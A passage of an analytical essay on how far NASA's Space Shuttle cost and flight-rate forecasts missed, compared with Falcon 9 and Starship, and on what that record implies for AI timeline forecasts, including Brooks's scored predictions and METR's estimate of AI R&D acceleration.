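| 50 | $59 million | $44 million | $104 million |

The low flight rate explains much, but not all, of the high cost. The 1972 forecast of $10.4 million a flight is about $32 million in 1993 dollars. Even at 50 flights a year, the average cost per flight would have been more than three times that. The marginal cost of a flight was by itself higher than the forecast.

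The last two rows are also too optimistic, because NASA could not have flown that often with the staff and equipment it had. The National Research Council's estimate works out at about three flights a year for each orbiter. At that rate, 24 flights a year would require eight orbiters and 50 would require about 17. NASA estimated in 1986 that a new orbiter would cost $2.2 billion. Buying 13 more at that price and spreading the cost over 25 years would add nearly $30 million, in 1993 dollars, to each flight at 50 flights a year. NASA would also have needed more simulators, processing buildings and launch crews. Larger orders for tanks and boosters would have made each one cheaper, but probably not by enough to cover these added costs.

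Fixed costs were also hard to cut when the Shuttle flew less. Pielke's table lists no flights in 1987 or 2004, but NASA spent $9.4 billion on the programme in 1987 and $5.0 billion in 2004, both in 2010 dollars. Some of the 1987 money probably went towards replacing Challenger.

After four years of flights, NASA was still underestimating the fixed costs. Hanushek took NASA's estimate of operating costs for 1989, at 24 flights, and treated half as fixed, which gives about $1.0 billion in 1982 dollars, or $1.4 billion in 1993 dollars. The 1993 figures imply fixed costs about twice as high.

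### What a flight really cost

Published figures for the cost of a Shuttle flight range from about $140 million to $1.5 billion, because they cover different expenses and use dollars of different years. The table below shows them in 2010 dollars, converted with the general price index that Pielke used.

| Figure | As published, per flight | In 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NASA forecast, March 1972 | $10.4 million (1971 dollars) | $46 million |
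| NASA forecast, June 1976 | $16.1 million (1975 dollars) | $55 million |
| Columbia board, mid-1980s | $140.5 million (1985 dollars) | $254 million |
| NASA, fiscal year 1991 | $358.1 million (1992 dollars) | $520 million |
| NASA, fiscal year 1993 | $413.5 million (1993 dollars) | $588 million |
| Pielke and Byerly, 1982–2010 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Pielke and Byerly, 1971–2010 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

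The mid-1980s figure is lower than what NASA was spending per flight. It almost exactly matches Hanushek's inflation-adjusted average operating cost for 12 flights a year ($126 million in 1982 dollars), so it probably reflects a higher flight rate than NASA achieved and excludes the cost of development and new orbiters. In 1985 NASA spent $5.6 billion (in 2010 dollars) on the whole programme and flew nine times, which works out to about $630 million a flight.

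Using an inflation factor from NASA, GAO calculated that a flight in fiscal year 1991 cost about seven times the 1976 forecast. With the general price index in the table, the cost was more than nine times the forecast.

The two highest figures come from Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly, who divided all programme spending by the number of flights. The $1.2 billion figure covers the operating years, including those without flights, and the $1.5 billion figure adds spending from 1971 to 1981. Lafleur's *Costs of US piloted programs* (2010) separately put the lifetime total at $198.6 billion in 2010 dollars, which is also nearly $1.5 billion for each of the 134 missions then planned.

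NASA's full plan of March 1972 implied an average cost of $28 million per flight, or about $123 million in 2010 dollars. This is the fairest forecast to compare with the actual lifetime average of $1.5 billion, about 12 times as much, because both figures include development and the fleet. NASA spent nearly three times as much as planned, over a much longer period, and made less than a quarter of the flights.

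### A projection from experience

In 1992 Pielke and Byerly used eight years of flight and cost records to project the Shuttle's performance over the next two decades. Pielke later compared the projection with what happened from 1991 to 2010, again in 2010 dollars:

| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 8 | 4.7 |
| Yearly cost | $6.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Cost per flight | About $800 million | About $1 billion |

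They were much closer on cost per flight than NASA had been in the 1970s, and the actual cost fell within their range of uncertainty. This was partly luck, because they overestimated both spending and the number of flights, and the errors partly cancelled out. Spending was lower than they forecast partly because NASA cut costs. In 1995 GAO reported that NASA had reduced Shuttle operating costs by 12.3 per cent after inflation between fiscal years 1992 and 1994.

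The Columbia accident reduced the number of flights, but the average from 1991 to 2002, before the accident, was only 6.2 a year. Pielke told Hsu (2011), in an interview for *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*, that by 1990 there was enough experience to conclude that flight rates would not rise by much. Yet the average from 1982 to 1990 was four flights a year, including the long interruption after Challenger, and he and Byerly had projected twice that. A forecast that the average would stay at four would have been more accurate.

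## What the case can tell people who forecast AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, often the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people can. People on both sides of the argument over timelines have drawn on the history of flight. The arguments below concern aircraft, rockets or space travel in general, and none relies on the Shuttle's flight rate, so applying the Shuttle's record to AI goes beyond what these writers argued.

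### Arguments from flight

Some sceptics argue that the history of technology cannot be used to predict when an invention like human-level AI will arrive. For example, early rocket engineers were right that people could reach space, but they also designed many craft that nobody has built. One reply is that spaceflight stalled because, unlike AI, it offered little profit in the near term. Another is that if nobody can date the invention, a confident forecast that it is far off is as weak as one that it is near.

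In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, cites this as a case where reasoning ahead about a technology worked. But Tsiolkovsky only worked out what was possible. He did not work out when it would happen or how often anyone would pay for it, and NASA's forecast for the Shuttle was wrong about both.

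In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared today's AI to early aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He expected AI to transform the world, as aeroplanes did. But an aeroplane can't reach the Moon however much it is improved, because rockets work on different principles, and he thought human-level AI would likewise need a new invention. A reader objected in a comment that there are many useful systems to build between today's AI and a human mind, whereas the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty.

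Brooks's analogy is about capability, since he thinks current methods are the wrong kind of machine. The Shuttle's history doesn't support this, because the Shuttle reached orbit on its first flight and its later problems were with cost and flight rate.

The reply about profit is only partly convincing, because the prospect of profit attracts effort but doesn't determine when a technology will arrive. Car and technology companies had strong reasons to develop self-driving cars quickly, but development has taken decades. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

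### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050. In his eighth update, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. Later that year, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more that were not due until 2026 to 2028. These are some of the results:

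| Prediction made in 2018 | Date given | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
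| Robots in use that carry parcels into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies had paused flights |
| Cargo on Mars for later crews | Not before 2026 | Not launched |

Part of this success comes from how the predictions are worded. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 stays correct if it happens in 2060 or never. Brooks's record, which he scores himself, shows that he was right to reject the early dates that companies were giving, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell when a technology will arrive. When he also gave a latest date, his results were mixed. He was right about when the next big thing in AI would arrive, though he had no idea that it would be language models, and wrong about weekly tourist flights.

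To forecast when SpaceX would land cargo on Mars, he had doubled the wait until the company's target of 2022. He now thinks even that was far too optimistic. But he says he also made a large error in the other direction by not foreseeing how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket.

### A false forecast or a late one

Falcon 9's first stage lands and flies again, but SpaceX throws away the upper stage. According to Brooks, the rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He describes this as sustained growth of 38 per cent a year, which is roughly how fast the cumulative total grew. Falcon 9 averaged about six flights a year in the first eight years and 67 a year in the next eight. By the end of 2025 SpaceX was launching more than three a week, and a typical booster flew over 20 times.

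That is about three times the rate NASA once promised for the Shuttle. Partly reusable launchers can therefore fly frequently, and NASA's forecast was about 40 years early for launchers of that kind, though it was wrong for the Shuttle itself.

The Falcon 9 booster reaches only a small fraction of orbital speed, so recovering it reduces the rocket's performance much less than returning a stage from orbit would. NASA designed the Shuttle to return the whole orbiter, with its crew and main engines, from orbit on every flight, whereas Falcon 9 carries people only a handful of times a year.

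SpaceX also found a source of demand that no planner in 1972 had listed. About half of Falcon 9's launches since early 2018 have been for SpaceX itself, to build Starlink, its satellite internet network. Heiss and Morgenstern had declined to count new uses that cheaper launches might create among the Shuttle's benefits. Such uses did eventually appear, but only after a launch company started its own internet service.

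Falcon 9's launch record is stronger evidence about flight frequency than about cost. Prices are also an unreliable guide to cost, because SpaceX can charge customers much more than a launch costs it, and NASA charged Shuttle customers much less than a launch cost.

SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, is a closer match for the Shuttle of the early 1970s, because the company means to recover both stages and made its forecasts before routine flights began. In November 2024 its president said she would not be surprised by 400 launches in the next four years. By the start of 2026 Starship had made 11 test flights. Six met their goals, and none was meant to reach orbit. Two more vehicles were destroyed on the ground in 2025. Brooks, who counts only orbital launches, counted zero of the 400 after one year. To reach 400 by the end of 2028, SpaceX would have to average 133 orbital launches a year. Its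 success with Falcon 9 makes that easier to imagine, but Falcon 9 took eight years to fly 46 times.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

NASA's flight-rate forecast predicted how much the Shuttle would be used. The Shuttle fell short technically, particularly in how long an orbiter took to prepare, but even with faster preparation there would have been too little cargo for the number of flights forecast. AI timelines usually forecast capability, so the Shuttle case is more useful for predicting how quickly people will put AI to work than for predicting what AI will be able to do.

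That distinction is central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether regulators and researchers could shorten that delay by making testing faster.

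Brooks expects a longer wait. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". His historical examples make slow adoption a reasonable starting assumption, but they can't show that the pace will never change.

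A company that uses AI to develop better AI avoids many of these delays. It is its own customer, as SpaceX was with Starlink, so it does not have to wait for hospitals, regulators or other customers to change their habits. If the work goes well, each generation of systems could help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team tentatively attributed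 about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

NASA had nothing comparable in 1972, because it was estimating the performance of a vehicle that nobody had built, while METR measured systems already in use. The estimate of how much AI progress has sped up is still rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At twice the earlier pace, a year brings as much progress as 24 months did before. At 2.9 times it brings about 35 months' worth, and even at 1.1 times it brings about 13.

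Forecasts that extend this trend are less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The Shuttle's history is a reason for caution, because NASA's optimists also had a real measurement, the X-15's quick turnaround, but it came from a much slower craft than the Shuttle.

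For AI, the corresponding jump may be from tasks with clear answers, which supplied much of METR's evidence, to open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Progress on tasks with clear answers will overstate how close AI is to running research by itself if that gap persists, though the extrapolation will look much better if it closes.

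AI forecasters can at least find out sooner whether their forecasts are right. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, whereas NASA waited nine years after the 1972 decision for a first flight. But frequent testing helps only while the tests still work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Experience does not guarantee a good forecast either. Even with eight years of Shuttle records, Pielke and Byerly projected too many flights.

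Demand for AI is easier to observe than demand for the Shuttle was in 1972, because AI companies already have paying customers. But NASA later had paying customers too, at subsidised prices, so it is more useful to ask whether AI customers will pay enough to cover the cost of both running the service and developing new models. If they won't, companies will depend on investors to keep developing models at the same pace, and a shortage of money could slow progress in capability as well as adoption.

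Both NASA and today's AI companies have had an incentive to make optimistic forecasts. NASA needed approval for its only new human spaceflight programme, and AI companies need investors to pay for expensive models. METR's position is different. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

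However, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In 1973 GAO could go through NASA's estimates item by item and discount them again, but outsiders cannot check the evidence behind METR's main conclusions in this way.

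Sceptics also have interests. Kapoor and colleagues set out their views while launching a research organisation to study the bottlenecks they describe, and Brooks has a robotics company. An interest is a good reason to check someone's reasoning, but it does not show that their conclusion is wrong.

### Why one chosen case moves the odds so little

Anyone who wants a failed technology forecast can find one, whether or not today's AI forecasts are sound. Brooks says openly of his comparison with flight that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works".

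A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that ambitious technology forecasts are either fairly reliable, with 70 per cent coming true, or unreliable, with 20 per cent coming true, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing some piece of evidence if forecasts are unreliable, divided by the chance of seeing it if they are reliable. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the forecasts succeed or fail independently, the results are:

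| Evidence | Chance if reliable | Chance if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | New probability that forecasts are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast picked at random failed | 30% | 80% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Someone searched ten forecasts for a failure and found one | 97% | Almost 100% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Someone searched ten forecasts for a success and found one | Almost 100% | 89% | 0.89 | 47% |
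| Someone reported all ten results, and seven were failures | 0.9% | 20% | 22 | 96% |

A failed forecast that someone went looking for is weak evidence that such forecasts usually fail, because the search would almost certainly have found one even if most had succeeded. The same problem applies to a success chosen this way, so neither the Shuttle's failure nor Falcon 9's success is much evidence about AI forecasts. The full set of results is far more informative, even though it contains three successes.

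A systematic review tries to supply that full set. The reviewer chooses a reference class, a group of past forecasts picked by a stated rule, and grades every one that is clear enough to judge. Brooks's scorecard partly follows this method, because he fixed the list in 2018 and reports his misses. Well-known futurists whose predictions have been graded mostly have poor records, especially those who expected exponential growth in nearly every field. People with detailed knowledge of an industry seem to have done better, although some of those examples came from a reviewer's memory, so selection bias could have affected the result.

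People could still disagree about which reference class to use. The Shuttle forecasts belong with others made a decade or more ahead about the use of a machine that did not yet exist. A forecast that AI will transform the whole economy by a certain date resembles these in many ways. An estimate of how much better next year's models will be at well-defined tasks resembles them much less, and is more fairly compared with other short-range projections from measured performance.
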